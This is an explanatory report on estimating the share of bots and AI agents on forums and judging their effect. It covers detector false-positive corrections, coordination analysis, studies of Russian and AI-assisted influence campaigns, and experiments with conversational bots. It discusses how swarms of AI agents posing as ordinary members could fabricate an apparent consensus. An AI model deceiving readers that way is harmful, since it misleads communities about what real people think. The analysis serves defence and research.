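A text detector can't separate agents from people who paste in a chatbot's words. La Cava and colleagues found that around 2% of users on average had AI-written comments, and that after the first wave of adoption about 20% of those users' comments were AI-written. This fits people who sometimes use a chatbot better than accounts that an agent runs full time, though a person and an agent could also take turns using the same account.

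The number of texts is also a poor guide to the number of accounts. Fifty AI-written comments could come from 50 people who each used a chatbot once, or from one agent, which could post that many in just over a day at the default setting described earlier. Since detectors need long texts, an agent that writes only short replies may not appear in the figures. The share of AI-written text can therefore be higher or lower than the share of text from agents.

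The largest recent study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), analysed 5.1 million pages from across the web, using the public archive Common Crawl. It estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. The share ranged from 5.8% on .gov sites to 29.5% on .com sites.

That 24% doesn't apply to forums. The archive lacks many social platforms because they require a login or block the programs that collect pages. The study left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, and it scored each comment thread as one document, so a thread with one AI-written comment could get the same label as a thread full of them. Web pages also include a lot of marketing by small businesses, which use AI for different reasons than people who answer strangers' questions do.

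The study by Visokay and colleagues is useful to a forum mainly for how it handled detector errors. They set their main detector to wrongly flag 1% of human texts in standard test collections. On real web pages from before 2022, when almost nothing on the web was AI-written, it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Without a correction, they would have reported that AI wrote more than a quarter of mixed-language pages before ChatGPT existed.

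### Correcting a count for false positives

Suppose 50 of a forum's 1,000 accounts (5%) are bots. The forum's detector catches 80% of the bots (its true positive rate, or TPR) and wrongly flags 10% of the humans (its false positive rate, or FPR).

1. The detector flags 80% of the 50 bots, which is 40 accounts.
2. It also flags 10% of the 950 humans, which is 95 accounts.
3. In total it flags 135 accounts, or 13.5% of the forum.
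4. Only 40 of those 135 are bots, or about 30%.

The raw count is nearly three times the actual number of bots, and a moderator who banned every flagged account would ban 95 people and 40 bots. This happens even though the detector correctly classifies 90% of humans, because humans far outnumber bots.

"False positive rate" can also mean different things. Yang and colleagues, in one example, use it for the share of flagged accounts that are human, but it can also mean the share of humans that the detector flags. In the forum above, the first is 70% and the second is 10%, so using the wrong one in the correction below will produce a meaningless estimate.

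If p is the true share of bots, the flagged share is

flagged = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Solving for p gives

p = (flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the example, p = (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.035 / 0.70 = 0.05, which recovers the true 5%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this model, with two detectors and different error rates for different kinds of page. The correction also avoids circularity, because the threshold can be anywhere as long as the forum measures both error rates at that threshold on accounts whose true status it already knows.

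These error rates are hard to measure accurately enough. The table shows the estimate for the same forum if the assumed false positive rate is wrong.

| False positive rate the forum assumes | Estimated share of bots |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11.3% |
| 8% | 7.6% |
| 10% (correct) | 5.0% |
| 12% | 2.2% |
| 15% | below zero |

An error of two percentage points can more than halve the estimate. Mistakes about the detection rate matter much less. The forum would estimate 5.8% if it believed that its detector caught 70% of bots, and 4.4% if it believed that the detector caught 90%.

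Testing a detector on only a few accounts gives an imprecise estimate of its false positive rate. If the detector flags 10 of 100 known humans, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5.5% to 17%, which puts the estimated share of bots between zero and nearly 11%. If it flags 100 of 1,000 known humans, the estimated share of bots narrows to between about 2% and 7%.

The accounts known to be human also have to resemble the forum's members. Moderators can easily verify regulars they know personally, but Botometer most often misclassified newcomers with one post. For this reason, *Social Bots* (2023) recommends labelling a batch of accounts from the setting under study. Suitable human samples are easier to find for text detectors, because the pre-ChatGPT threads suggested earlier as a baseline can be used.

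Visokay and colleagues also tried a better, commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the older web pages, and it flagged only two. With so few false positives, the estimate needs almost no correction for wrongly flagged humans, and the main remaining error is AI text that the detector misses. But the pages tested had at least 500 characters, and many forum comments are shorter.

### Checking by hand

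A forum can avoid relying on error rates measured elsewhere by examining one random sample of the flagged accounts and another of the rest. In the example, 30% of the flagged accounts and 1.2% of the others are bots. Flagged accounts make up 13.5% of the total, so the overall share of bots is 13.5% × 0.30 + 86.5% × 0.012, or about 5%. The sample of unflagged accounts has to be large, because 100 of them would contain only about one bot.

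Such a check can change a result greatly. In the vaccine study, Botometer flagged 3.9% of the accounts, and about 4% of the flagged accounts that Gallwitz and Kreil examined used any automation. Multiplying the two gives about 0.16% of all accounts, not counting any bots the tool missed.

Checking accounts by hand was easier when bots couldn't hold a conversation. In the study of the mask debate, active exchanges with other users counted as a sign that an account was human, but AI agents can now hold such exchanges too. Checkers need other evidence, such as a statement from the operator, a reply to a request for verification, or the timing of posts. If the evidence is unclear, it is better to record the account as "unknown" and calculate the result twice, once counting all the unknowns as humans and once counting them all as agents.

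### Finding accounts that act together

Cresci and colleagues note that some researchers have proposed moving effort from detecting bots to detecting coordinated behaviour. One operator's accounts usually serve the same goal, so they may leave similar traces even if each looks human on its own. This approach can also find coordinated accounts that people run by hand, which a bot detector isn't meant to catch.

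*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco et al., 2021) sets out a general method and applies it to traces such as shared images, reposts and sequences of hashtags. A similar analysis of links has six steps.

The analyst makes a table with a row for each account and a column for each link, and marks which accounts posted which links. Votes, images or the threads an account joins can replace links.

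Rare links should get more weight, because two accounts that both post an obscure blog are more likely to be connected than two that both post the day's top news story. A common weight is w = ln(N/d), where N is the number of accounts and d is the number that posted the link.

**The similarity of each pair of accounts** is the cosine similarity used earlier for the meaning of texts, applied here to the rows of the table. Before any weighting, it is the number of links the two accounts share divided by the square root of the product of their link totals. If two accounts have each posted 20 links and 10 are the same, their similarity is 10 / √(20 × 20) = 0.5.

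Weighting can greatly change the similarity score. Suppose 500 of 1,000 accounts posted each of the 10 shared links, while only 10 accounts posted each of the other links. The shared links then have a weight of 0.69 and the others 4.61, and the similarity drops from 0.5 to 0.02. If the counts are reversed, so that the shared links are the rare ones, it rises to 0.98.

Overlap between the links two accounts post suggests coordination only if it is greater than chance would produce. If two accounts each picked 20 links at random from 1,000, they would share 0.4 links on average, so sharing 10 would be extraordinary. If a small forum only ever discusses 40 links, two random sets of 20 share 10 on average, so the same overlap would not be evidence of coordination. Analysts can estimate the effect of chance by shuffling the links among accounts many times, keeping each account's total and each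 link's popularity the same, and counting how often a pair becomes as similar as the real one. The cut-off must be strict because a forum with 1,000 accounts has 499,500 pairs, so a result that chance produces once in 1,000 pairs will turn up about 500 times.

The analyst groups the remaining pairs by drawing a line between every two accounts that pass the test. Clusters of accounts with many lines between them are the candidates for coordination.

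Someone inspects each cluster by reading the posts and checking when the accounts were created, what they promote and whether they say they are connected. Pairs that look suspicious in the table often have a simple explanation, such as both members subscribing to the same newsletter.

### Real campaigns and varied text

A genuine grassroots campaign can look just like a network of fake accounts in this analysis. A tenants' group may send its members a link and a suggested message, and ask them all to post on the evening before a council vote. The members then post the same rare link within an hour of each other, in nearly the same words, but they are coordinating openly. Fans promoting an album produce the same pattern, and so do people reacting to breaking news without any contact with each other.

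Coordinated behaviour is inauthentic when it involves deception, and similar posting isn't evidence of deception. Outside researchers can often show that accounts act together, but rarely that one operator controls them. Platforms are better placed to tell because they can see private data such as sign-in records. Even these can mislead, since students in a dormitory, for example, may share an internet connection.

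Language models make similar wording a less reliable sign of coordination. Agents can vary their phrasing, so two of their posts may be no more alike than posts by two strangers who agree. Coordination may still be visible in what the accounts promote, whom they answer or how they vote, but these patterns are also harder to detect if the accounts spend most of their time on unrelated conversations. Finding no coordinated clusters is therefore weaker evidence that a forum has no coordinated accounts than it was when campaigns copied and pasted their posts.

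Agents can look coordinated even when their owners have no connection, because a shared model, default schedule or checklist such as Moltbook's can make their posts similar in wording and timing. To account for this, an analyst can compare a suspicious cluster with agents known to be independent, as well as with human members.

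## Judging whether bots and covert campaigns changed what people saw or believed

Even an exact count of a forum's automated accounts doesn't show whether they had any effect. An operator may post thousands of comments that nobody reads, and a false story may reach millions of people who don't believe it. Reports on bots and covert campaigns often treat four questions as one, though each needs different evidence.

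| Question | Evidence that answers it | What people often use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone post it? | The posts, and proof of who ran the accounts | A detector's score |
| Did people see it? | Logs of what appeared on people's screens | Follower counts |
| Did real people pass it on? | Shares and replies from people with no link to the operator | Total shares and likes |
| Did it change anyone's mind? | Beliefs before and after, compared with those of similar people who didn't see it | Views, shares or the operator's own boasts |

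A headline can accurately report a covert campaign's posts, views, repeated praise or sales without showing that the campaign persuaded anyone. Suppose an operator posts 500 disguised advertisements for one brand of boiler on a home-repair forum. People open those threads 40,000 times, but some leave before reaching the advertisements. Thirty other accounts repeat the praise, but ten of them belong to the same operator. Sales of the boiler rise, but its price also falls that month, so the advertisements may not have caused the increase.

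### What studies of Twitter bots measured

The best-known evidence that bots help false stories spread comes from Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017), in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*. They collected 13.6 million public tweets from May 2016 to March 2017. The tweets linked to 389,569 articles on 120 websites that news and fact-checking organisations had listed as unreliable. They scored samples of the accounts with Botometer, the detector described earlier, and used a threshold of 0.5 to separate bots from humans.

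In a random sample of 915 accounts, 6% counted as bots, but they posted 31% of the tweets. Among the 961 most active accounts, 33% counted as bots. Bots were especially common in the first few seconds after an article appeared on Twitter. They also tended to mention users with many followers. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets that all linked to the same false claim about illegal votes. People did most of the retweeting, and they retweeted links from bots as much as links from other people.

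This is good evidence that real people passed on what the flagged accounts posted, but weaker evidence that those accounts made stories go viral, because the timing analysis covered only the 1,000 most viral stories. If bots promote every article from these sites in its first seconds, including the many that nobody else shares, their early activity can't explain why a few articles went viral.

Shao and colleagues also tried removing accounts from a network of 630,368 accounts that had retweeted one another, to see how much content disappeared. Removing the most retweeted accounts had the largest effect, and those accounts were unlikely to be bots. Removing likely bots was the second-best way to reduce the number of unreliable articles. This calculation assumes that nobody else would have posted the same links if the bots hadn't.

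Vosoughi and colleagues (2018) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They compared true and false stories that fact-checkers had examined, and found that the false ones spread further on Twitter. They attributed this mainly to people, because bots spread true and false stories about equally. Shao and colleagues see no contradiction with their own results. Most of the articles they collected had never been fact-checked, and they say Vosoughi's team didn't consider bots that reshare links first posted by people.

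González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021) compared bots with other kinds of account in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*. Their data covered about 1.5 million tweets, according to González-Bailón's talk *The Influence of Automated Accounts on Social Media* (2021). Verified accounts, whose owners Twitter had confirmed, were significantly more visible than unverified bots. Penn Today reported that verified media accounts were also more central to the spread of information, although there were far fewer of them. But bots attracted more attention than ordinary human accounts.

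These findings can all be true at once, since the studies differ mainly in what they compare bots with. A few bots can post a large share of the links to unreliable sites, while false stories spread faster than true ones with or without bots, and a newspaper's account gets more attention than any bot. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *Twitter Bots May Not Be as Influential as You Think*, González-Bailón said that further work would have to test whether bots have more influence when they hijack hashtags or exploit ranking algorithms.

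Even a bot with a large audience may have few people to persuade. *Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump* (2023) describes a small number of bots that posted a disproportionate share of tweets and had a large combined following. Bots promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory had less impact per account than the others, probably because a high proportion of their followers already shared their politics. Impact here is a calculated score, so it suggests where persuasion was possible but doesn't show that it happened.

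### How detector errors affect these results

Shao and colleagues flagged 6% of the accounts in their random sample as bots, which is only about 55 accounts. Suppose Botometer caught 80% of bots and wrongly flagged 5% of humans. The correction formula given earlier then puts the true share of bots at 1.3%, and about 45 of the 55 flagged accounts would belong to people. In that case, very active humans might have posted most of the 31% of tweets that the study attributes to bots.

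Shao and colleagues report that high bot scores weren't a side effect of heavy posting, and that other thresholds led to the same conclusions. These checks make the result more credible, but changing the threshold doesn't help if some humans score close to the maximum. Gallwitz and Kreil found many newcomers with such scores when they checked flagged accounts by hand.

Detection errors also affect studies that find bots unimportant. Vosoughi's team used Botometer as well, so it counted any bots the tool missed as people. Random errors put some bots in the human group and some humans in the bot group, which makes the two look more alike than they are. If the detector mostly mislabels one type of person, such as highly active partisans, the study can instead show a difference that doesn't exist.

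### Russia's Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran accounts that posed as Americans during the 2016 US presidential election. Research on the agency doesn't depend on a bot detector because Twitter identified the accounts itself, though it hasn't explained in detail how.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied 1,496 American Twitter users. A polling firm surveyed them in April 2016 and again just before the election, and afterwards asked how they had voted. The researchers also collected the 1.2 billion tweets posted over eight months by every account these people followed, and searched them for posts from the agency.

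They estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the agency's tweets. That sounds like a huge audience, but most of those people would have seen very few:

- About 1% of the respondents, or 15 people, accounted for 70% of all exposures. A tenth of the respondents accounted for 98%.
- In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's timeline contained about four of the agency's tweets a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median respondent's contained none.
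- People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many in their timelines as Democrats or independents did. Most of them probably already favoured Trump.

By election day, 75 to 80% of exposures to foreign campaigns came from retweets, mostly by ordinary people whom respondents followed.

Eady and colleagues looked for changed minds by comparing each person's answers before and near the end of the campaign. The questions covered eight policy issues, political ideology and how far apart the candidates seemed. People with more of the agency's tweets in their timelines didn't change their views in a measurably different way from people with fewer or none, and their votes didn't shift towards Trump.

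Bail and colleagues (2020) had earlier studied Americans who interacted with the agency's accounts in late 2017, and found no substantial effect on their attitudes or behaviour. By then the election was a year past and Twitter had removed many of the accounts. The study also covered only one month, which Bail and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, according to Eady and colleagues. The earlier study could not have detected an effect on the 2016 vote, so the two studies support each other less than their similar conclusions suggest.

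### What a null result can exclude

A study that finds no effect may be too small to detect one. Eady and colleagues therefore calculated which effects were too large to fit their data. For 17 of 18 outcomes, they could rule out a relationship stronger than 0.2 standard deviations. If an outcome on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 20 points, 0.2 standard deviations would be four points.

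Much smaller effects remain possible. Eady and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which targeted advertisements moved people's positions on political issues by about 0.01 standard deviations, a twentieth of the smallest effect their own study could rule out. An experiment with two equal groups needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. That is 400 people per group for an effect of 0.2, and 160,000 for an effect of 0.01. Few studies of a covert campaign will be large enough to detect an effect as small as a typical advertisement has.

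For votes, the best estimate was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. These figures describe Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults. If the tweets influenced nobody else, a shift of 0.78 points towards Trump among Twitter users is a shift of about 0.16 points among all adults. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so the margin would move by about a third of a point, which is less than the 0.77 points by which Trump won Wisconsin. This rough calculation assumes that Twitter users voted at the same rate as everyone else and that the effect was the same in every state.

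The interval also doesn't account for bias. Nobody assigned the tweets at random, so people who received many of them may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected their views. The data show which tweets could have appeared in a person's timeline, but not which ones the person read. Since a small group, mostly strong Republicans, received nearly all the exposure, the study can't show how undecided voters would have reacted to the same tweets.

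The study also covers only Twitter, so it excludes the agency's activity on other platforms and the hacking of political opponents. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which gave them a reason to distrust the election. A study that compares people with different amounts of exposure can't detect this effect, because news coverage of the campaign reached everyone.

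### How to read the Breakout Scale

Much of the public evidence on campaigns that use language models comes from OpenAI, which bans the ChatGPT accounts involved and publishes reports on the campaigns. People directed these campaigns and used ChatGPT as a writing tool, so the reports don't show what AI agents could do with little supervision.

OpenAI rates their impact on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. He later joined OpenAI. The scale has six categories:

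1. The campaign stays on one platform, and few real people pick it up.
2. It appears on several platforms but few real people pick it up, or it stays on one platform and real people do.
3. It appears on several platforms and real people pick it up.
4. It spreads beyond social media, for example when mainstream news outlets repeat its claims.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

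The scale measures how far material travels, so even a high rating is not evidence that anyone changed their mind. It is also of little use for judging damage to a forum itself, because a campaign that took over a single forum's discussions would stay in Category 1 or 2 if nobody outside noticed.

### Comments that few people noticed

None of the campaigns in OpenAI's first report, in 2024, rose above Category 2, according to The Decoder. The 2025 cases were similar. In one, a marketing company in the Philippines used ChatGPT to write short comments praising President Marcos or attacking his vice-president. OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025) counts at least thousands of these comments on TikTok and Facebook. Most of the comments that investigators found had no likes, replies or shares, and the rest had only single-digit numbers. OpenAI rated the operation Category 2. Real interest may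 have been even lower, since dozens of the network's accounts were commenting on videos from its own five TikTok channels.

The other 2025 case, STORM-2035, was a probable Iranian operation that had returned after an earlier ban. Its accounts posed on X as residents of countries including the United States and Ireland. A typical post had 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments, according to OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025), which rates the operation Category 1.

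OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described accounts, probably run from China, that posed as Americans and blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. The accounts often posted their comments next to links to genuine news reports. OpenAI found no evidence of "meaningful breakout" beyond the operation's own activity. In the same report, it gave a Category 1 rating to a separate Chinese campaign about technology and tariffs.

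A campaign can get few likes and still achieve its goal. The operators of High Five wanted to flood Facebook's comment sections, which can make other people's comments harder to find whether or not anyone likes the campaign's comments. OpenAI judged that they had succeeded only partly, at best. To assess this kind of harm, a forum would have to measure the campaign's share of the comments near the top of a thread.

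Some campaigns try to silence people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose status reports listed tactics such as filing abusive complaints against dissidents' social media accounts. If a platform removes an account because of false complaints, the campaign has changed what people see without having to persuade them.

### Articles that reached larger audiences

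Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped covert operators write more and translate better, but did not help them get their material in front of people in a credible way. Later cases support him. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. The posting account's popularity appeared to matter more than the use of AI.

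Operators can build their own audience or reach people through someone else's. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described social media posts promoting a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. Of the 36 articles investigators checked on its website, 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The posts typically had few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category 3.

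Two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 reached further. In the Iranian one, which OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls "Bogus Bylines", the operators invented seven journalists and offered their articles to real publications. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that about a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 of these articles. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which received few likes, views or replies.

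This contrast suggests that getting articles past an editor helped the operators more than posting large numbers of comments. It doesn't show how many people read the articles, let alone believed them, because a follower count includes people who never saw a given link.

The Russian operation, "Dark Clark", ran a research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently didn't know who they worked for. Its operators also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk reports that at least some of the operation's false stories spread far enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the first time it had given that rating, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

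AI-written text probably explains little of that reach. Much of the centre's published work appeared to be original research by its employees, and the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. OpenAI said both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Operators' own reports of success may also be unreliable, because people reporting to a superior have a reason to exaggerate.

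### What the caught campaigns leave out

OpenAI can only report the campaigns it detects, which may not be typical. Crude campaigns that reuse the same wording are easier to find, which would make covert campaigns look less effective than they are. But campaigns that make the news attract investigators, which would make covert campaigns look more effective than they are. The ratings have risen from at most Category 2 in 2024 to Category 5 in 2026, but with so few cases, the rise could be due to better detection as easily as better campaigns.

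Operators can also switch to models that OpenAI doesn't control. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. Later status reports suggested the campaign had gone ahead without its help. They described a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, which partly used AI models running on the operators' own machines. If an operator relies entirely on such models, OpenAI has no prompts to examine. In GZERO Media's *Generative influence*, Georgetown University researcher Josh Goldstein had already warned against reading too much into OpenAI's early findings.

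OpenAI also rates how much effect misuse of its own product has. It has a reason to play this down, although the Category 5 rating shows that it doesn't always do so. In the data-centre case it had another interest, because the campaign criticised data centres, which OpenAI depends on. Its main conclusion there was cautious, but *How China Is Meddling in America’s AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) cited the report while calling China an "extraordinarily influential force" in the debate. *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes* (Nickel, Khorram and Wendler, 2026) predicted that the report would fuel claims by Republicans and supporters of AI that there was foreign meddling.

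The report showed that someone had posted the comments but found no evidence that they had shifted public opinion. Treating the campaign as influential is unfair to the many people who have their own reasons to worry about electricity bills. A forum that finds a covert campaign can reduce the risk of this by announcing how many posts there were, how many people saw them, and how many replied.

### Could a swarm of agents fabricate a consensus?

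Schroeder and colleagues argue that past campaigns are a poor guide to what agents could do. They accept that the Internet Research Agency had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, but they attribute this partly to the limits of human staff, who cost money, post slowly and need time to learn what works. A swarm of agents could post around the clock, test many versions of a message and maintain convincing characters in many communities at once.

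Their central concern is fabricated consensus. Agents that seem unconnected all express the same view and like each other's posts. Readers mistake these copies of one judgment for independent ones, conclude that most people hold the view, and move towards it. This argument is based partly on evidence and partly on projection.

| Step | What researchers or investigators have documented | What remains a projection |
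|---|---|---|
| One operator runs many distinct characters | Agents that keep memories, and human teams that run thousands of fake accounts | Thousands of AI characters that coordinate with little supervision |
| The characters pass as ordinary members | AI-written falsehoods that people rate as more human-like than those people wrote | Agents that fool a community's regulars for months |
| They make one view look popular | Simple bots that repeat messages, and campaigns like High Five that post comments in bulk | Agents that adapt the message to each community and learn from the response |
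| Members mistake this for real agreement | Experiments in which votes or other people's estimates influenced participants | The same effect from a swarm on a real forum |
| Members change their minds and spread the view | Language models that shifted firmly held beliefs in laboratory settings | A lasting change in public opinion |

Schroeder and colleagues call the harms to democracy conditional and expect them mainly on platforms that reward coordinated messages and do little to check where posts come from. They also expect some people to become more sceptical or turn to established news outlets, which would limit the damage.

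The low engagement seen so far counts against the argument if a covert campaign's main difficulty is reaching people. The agency's tweets mostly reached a small group of strong partisans, and news media and politicians posted far more. Cheaper and better text wouldn't have changed either fact. OpenAI's finding that similar posts did well or badly depending on the account supports the same conclusion. A swarm would have to build up followers over months or use its own likes to push posts up the rankings. González-Bailón and De Domenico's results don't settle whether the second method works.

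Reaching people is much easier on a forum than on X. A new account on X has almost no audience, but a reply in a forum thread usually appears under the question for everyone who opens it. If a thread about a planning proposal has three comments in favour and seven against, five agents posting in favour would make it eight in favour and seven against. If nobody liked or shared their comments, engagement figures would make the campaign look like a failure, even if every reader came away with the wrong idea of what the members think.

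Low engagement with covert campaigns on social networks is only weak evidence that a forum is safe from fabricated consensus. The tactic might still fail there, because regulars may notice five strangers who all arrive to argue for the same proposal, and people who believe most others disagree with them don't always change their minds.

A forum can test whether its members misjudge one another's views. It could ask a sample of members what share of the membership supports a proposal, then privately poll members the moderators know are real people. If members guess 55% on average and the poll finds 30%, the discussion is giving them a false picture. A few prolific posters can cause the same gap, so to check whether covert accounts contributed, the forum would also need to compare members who read the threads where it later found those accounts with similar members who didn't. To find out whether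 the false picture changed anyone's own view, it would need to have asked the same people what they thought before the campaign began.

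## Testing how agents change conversation between people

If people reply to each other less after agents join a forum, the agents may not be the cause. Members may have been leaving already, or operators may have sent their agents to busy threads, where strangers seldom talk to each other more than once. Researchers try to isolate the agents' effect by comparing conversations that have automated participants with similar ones that don't. Five studies made such comparisons for rule-based bots, a platform's own commenting bot, AI writing tools, AI summaries and agents. Some found livelier conversation and others found worse, largely because they measured different things.

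### Helper and moderation bots on Reddit

The study by Hani Safadi, John Lalor and Nicholas Berente mentioned earlier has the longest record. They analysed almost 70 million posts in Reddit communities where bot activity increased between 2005 and 2019. They tested whether a rise in bot activity predicted a later change in who talked to whom, counting only conversations between people. They treated bots that reply with content, such as WikiTextBot, separately from bots that enforce rules.

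Roddel (2025) reports in *Bots increase online user engagement but stifle meaningful discussion, study shows* that as reply bots became more active, people interacted with a wider variety of others but had fewer back-and-forth discussions. Direct reciprocity fell, while generalised reciprocity, in which someone who has received an answer goes on to answer a third person, rose. A home-repair forum may lose little from this because someone with a broken boiler just needs an answer, but a support group would lose more.

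*The Effect of Bots on Human Interaction in Online Communities* (Safadi, Lalor and Berente, 2021), an earlier conference paper, reported that reply bots increased the "depth of discourse", which seems to contradict the finding of shallower contact. The two findings can both be true if depth means the length of a chain of replies. A chain in which ten people each comment once is ten comments deep, but no two of them have replied to each other.

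Moderation bots were associated with less centralised networks, in which well-connected members attracted a smaller share of new contacts. Roddel explains that key members used to work with each other and the wider community to set and enforce norms, and that automated enforcement made this less necessary. Tired moderators may welcome the change, but a forum loses something if newcomers no longer meet the people who can explain its rules. *The Impact of Governance Bots on Sense of Virtual Community* (Smith, Alam and colleagues, 2022) found that Reddit users who considered moderation bots effective also reported a stronger sense of community. This is a correlation between two opinions held by the same people, and someone who is fond of a forum may rate everything about it highly.

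The main weakness of the Reddit study is that nobody assigned bots to communities at random. Communities tend to add bots as they grow, and growth alone can reduce reciprocity. Suppose each member replies to five others at random. The chance that someone you replied to also replied to you is 5 in 50, or 10%, in a forum of 51 people, but only 1% in a forum of 501. Checking which change came first helps rule out that changes in conversation led people to add bots, but earlier growth could still have caused both.

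### A bot that comments when someone calls it

Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform, runs an account called CommentRobot that uses a language model to comment on people's posts. Users tag the account to request a comment, and it answers only about 40% of the time. *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?* (Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov, 2025) could therefore compare posts that received a bot comment with posts that didn't.

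INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025) describes research covering more than 106,000 posts by 64,000 users in January 2024. Posts with a bot comment received 23% more comments and 11% more likes. Lysyakov said that people often engaged with other users in the discussion rather than directly with the bot.

The bot was more likely to answer less active users, and it answered plain requests for a comment far more often than questions. The researchers adjusted for such differences and also compared posts by the same user, and the bot's effect remained. Another check used moments when many people were calling the bot at once, which made it less likely to answer any one of them. This check implied about 17 times as many comments, an implausibly large effect, so it does little to confirm the 23% figure.

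A randomised experiment with 348 Weibo users gives better evidence of cause. Participants saw posts with no comment, a human comment or a bot comment. They were more willing to engage with posts that had either type of comment, and Gies College of Business' *Platforms launch chatbots to help users ‘socialize’, but do they work?* (2025) reports no significant difference between the two. A relevant early comment may therefore help a post whether a person or a bot writes it. But participants only rated how likely they were to like or comment, which takes less effort than doing so.

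*Does Social Bot Help Socialize?* reports that the people who received bot comments mainly wrote more posts involving the bot. They didn't post more overall. If their total stayed the same, the posts involving the bot replaced ones they would have written about something else.

### Writing tools and summaries

AI can also change a conversation without taking part in it. Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, gave people AI tools but left every decision to post with them. They recruited 680 Americans and put them in groups of five, which discussed cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats and universal basic income for ten minutes each. They assigned whole groups at random to have no AI or one of four tools:

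- a chat assistant
- ideas for starting a conversation
- feedback on draft comments
- ready-made replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral

All four tools led people to write longer comments. With the chat assistant, the average length rose from about 19 words to 29. Conversation starters also spread the comments more evenly among the five participants. But people in the chat assistant and conversation starter groups rated the other participants' comments as less informative and lower in quality, and every tool increased the number of dislikes.

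The tools also made people more likely to suspect one another of using AI. Participants in groups without AI believed that 13.8% of the others were using it, compared with 38 to 44% in groups with a tool. Yet only 13 to 16% of comments in the chat groups directly overlapped with the assistant's text. People may have discounted comments that others had mostly written themselves.

Møller and colleagues also report that AI use lowered the quality of later conversation, even among people who weren't using the tool, but the evidence on replies is uneven. Participants in the groups with conversation starters rated the replies they received about 0.3 points lower on a five-point scale. After adjustment for demographics, the falls in the chat and feedback groups were small enough to be due to chance, and ratings didn't fall in the groups with ready-made replies. The statistical tests also appear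 to treat participants as independent, although the five people in a group were rating the same conversation. There were only about 25 groups per tool, so the results are less certain than they would be with 680 independent participants.

*AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on simulated social media. People who saw AI summaries wrote better comments, without a systematic rise in toxicity, but engaged less with the threads. Someone who has read a summary has less reason to open the thread, which is useful to a reader in a hurry but leaves fewer people to correct or add to it.

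Participants' comments also became more similar in meaning to the summaries. Heseltine and colleagues see this as a sign that summaries steer what people argue. That is plausible, but comments that respond to what others have said would also resemble an accurate summary of the thread. Whether the similarity is harmful depends on what the summary leaves out.

Summaries can also mislead people about what others think. In an experiment with 144 participants, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) found that people conformed to the majority more when they saw the percentage of commenters who agreed than when they only read the comments. Written summaries instead made polarised threads look more balanced than they were, and participants changed their opinions less.

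### Agents in student discussions

Only one of the five studies, by Chakraborty and colleagues, had agents post as ordinary members. Over four days in November 2026, 221 students on a marketing course discussed Thanksgiving memories for extra credit. Three threads had only human participants, three included generic agents, and three included agents with personas, each with an age, a gender and a writing style based on real Reddit comments. After every two human comments, the software gave one of four agents a chance to respond, and agents wrote about a third of the comments in their threads.

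| | No agents | Generic agents | Persona agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 73 | 74 | 74 |
| Comments per student | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Comments by agents | 0 | 74 | 79 |
| Students who got no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Replies to other students, per student | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Replies to agents, per student | none | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Students who posted a second time | 56% | 55% | 58% |
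| Similarity among students' comments | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Fewer students went without a reply, but this counts replies from agents. The table can be used to estimate how many got no reply from another student. In the threads with generic agents, the 74 students received about 26 replies from one another (74 × 0.35). Even if each reply went to a different student, 48 students (65%) got no reply from another student, compared with 63% in the human-only threads.

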